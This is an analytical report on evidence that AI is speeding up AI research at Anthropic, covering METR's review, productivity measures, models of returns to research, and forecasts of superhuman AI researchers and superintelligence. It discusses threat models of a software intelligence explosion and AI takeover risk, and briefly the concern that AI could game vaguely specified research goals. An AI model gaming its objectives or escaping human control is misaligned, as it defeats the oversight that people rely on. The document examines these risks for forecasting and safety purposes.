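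Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it might help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is directly relevant to the dispute over compute for experiments, but readers can't verify it.

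METR's access revealed a gap between what Anthropic published and what it believed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

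### Why productivity figures mislead

Most estimates of how much AI helps individual workers are higher than METR's estimate that AI makes overall progress about 2 times as fast, but estimates of how much AI increases the value of their work are not.

| Measure | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Value of respondents' work, METR survey, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Speed of respondents' work, same survey | 3 times |
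| Code merged per Anthropic contributor per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's own speed, informal polls, October 2026 | 12 times |

People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved enough since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is a reason to distrust later surveys.

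Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR expected answers about speed to overstate the gain in value, since a person might finish a task three times as fast with AI but have taken it on only because AI made it easy.

Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, and cited a staff survey. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

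The code figure is more objective, but it measures only quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that the increase implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true gain is smaller.

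The October polls were even looser, since staff voted with emoji on the messaging service Slack, and it is unclear what they meant by "12 times faster". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if every employee could work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought such a gain very unlikely at the time.

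Another measure is how much work people hand over to AI. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against inferring an intelligence explosion from this trend. He noted that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify well enough to delegate.

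### How much extra research a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in three steps. With software and training compute each contributing half of normal progress, they work as follows:

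1. Training compute grows at its old pace, so software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
2. If labour and compute for experiments are equally important (a σ of 1), and only labour has risen above its old trend, labour has to increase by a factor of 3², or 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so after several months even more labour is necessary. Cotra puts the total at perhaps 10 times.

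This agrees well with the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement is only weak evidence for either. METR's plausible range for the speedup in overall progress is 1.3 to 3 times, and over that range the first two steps give 2.6 to 25 times as much labour. If AI caused only part of the doubling and made progress 1.7 times as fast, they give about 6 times as much.

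The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments has grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts this because METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later came to see experimental compute as a likely cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much experimental compute as the old trend would have given them, the second step would require 4.5 times as much labour instead of 9.

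### Why a faster pace does not show that r exceeds 1

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, software progress might not be able to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. That requires r, the returns to software research, to be above 1. A loop with a lower r can still double the pace of progress. Suppose AI takes over all research and the stock of chips grows as fast as the human research workforce did before. The law of motion then implies that, for any r below 1, the pace of software progress eventually settles at

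1 / (1 − r)

times its old level. At an r of 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays there.

The next table compares this case with two others in which the pace of software progress has also just doubled. In all three, β is 0.5, software efficiency originally doubled every six months, and other research inputs keep growing at the rate that sustained that original pace.

| Cause of the doubling | At first | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
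|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off gain in research effort | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Full automation, r = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full automation, r = 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 21 |

The one-off gain fades because researchers reach the harder improvements sooner, while research effort grows no faster than before. Extra hiring or a single large purchase of chips for experiments would produce the same pattern.

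Another year of measurements could distinguish these cases if AI already did all the research. While companies are still automating, the pace can keep rising at any r, because each newly automated task adds a one-off gain. METR observed Anthropic at this stage. To interpret a further acceleration, analysts would need to know how fast staff and experimental compute had grown and how much more of the work AI had taken over. The clearest sign of an r above 1 would be a pace that kept rising after AI had taken over nearly all the research, without faster growth in compute.

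Until then, forecasters can estimate how much each gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by more than about 15%. Cotra's tenfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 3.2-fold if experimental compute matters as much as labour. Anthropic's best models have gained at least 16 points since early 2025, so the increase averages at most 7.5% per point, half the threshold. Lifland and colleagues argue, however, that the increase per point must have been growing recently. If so, an average over the whole period understates the current effect of each point.

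In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson examined three links in the same loop. He wrote that the first, from more capable AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had thought. He revised his view of the second, from labour to total research effort, only slightly. A twofold speed-up from labour is evidence against a compute shortage holding research back from the start, but a shortage could still do so later. The third, from research effort to more capable AI, also looked a little stronger to him because reinforcement learning had made progress easier.

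Davidson argued that anyone who accepts the acceleration has to revise at least one of these links upward. If AI did not supply the extra research, ordinary research must have achieved more than expected. Tadepalli's explanation avoids this conclusion, because unusually fast growth in experimental compute would speed up progress without strengthening any of the links. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has only moderately changed his estimate of how likely an explosion is to follow.

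### Mathematics as a preview

AI has already gone from below expert level to beyond it in parts of mathematics, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the same to happen in AI research. In 2024 the best models could solve hardly any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by October 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI crossed the human range in about two years, compared with 49 in chess, though developers were increasing compute very quickly at the time. This rapid progress suggests that gains around the human level can be easy where computers can check the answers.

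OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

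A 9% success rate is excellent when an attempt costs little and a computer can check the result. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). The same success rate could be very expensive in AI research if each idea needed a large training run to test.

Toby Ord raises a different objection in an essay that Patel quotes. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, even though it is starting to automate proof. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. A tireless search through known ideas could therefore be more useful to AI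 companies than to mathematicians. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

Patel's reply is convincing for improvements that researchers can recognise once they have tested them. Whether AI research as a whole can be checked this way is less clear. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he takes up a criticism from Cindy Wu, who wrote that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel suggests several such measures:

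- how well a model predicts text it has not seen
- how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity

These measurements are hard to fake, and the first has guided language model development for years, but a company has to train a model before it can make them. A mathematical proof can be checked on its own, while a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI will come up with useful research ideas than that it can test them quickly.

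Wu also argued that progress depends on good data, which AI can't simply generate. Patel points to a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In it, better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (a model's main training on text) than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This supports his case for pre-training, but it does not show that AI could produce good training data for work where success is hard to define.

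### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues revised the forecasts from their AI Futures Model. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The speedup put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

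They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research taste at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Continue the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
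| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of them extend a short run of data from the same company. With the last method, if a model gave the outcome less than a 4% chance, the few simulations that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of their model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

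Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thinks that AI could improve itself rapidly and that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still outcompete people in the outside world. He wants companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

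Others gave a range of dates for different events. Jurkovic (*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, 2026) and Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) moved towards earlier dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical than Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |
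| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | median perhaps early 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | about one in three within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Software intelligence explosion | over 50% within three years |
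| Erdil | Software intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |

The first two rows concern when takeoff could start. The other rows also depend on how hard it is to get from an excellent AI researcher to AI that surpasses people at everything, or on how long software progress can keep accelerating. METR's evidence bears much more on when takeoff could start than on these later questions. This is Tadepalli's main reply to the AI Futures Project. He argues that METR's evidence gives no reason to abandon the view that AI will automate AI research and then stall for lack of data from other fields.

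Kokotajlo expects limitations such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could support such rapid progress. His median date for full automation is 2040. Observing companies where people still direct most of the research cannot settle this disagreement.
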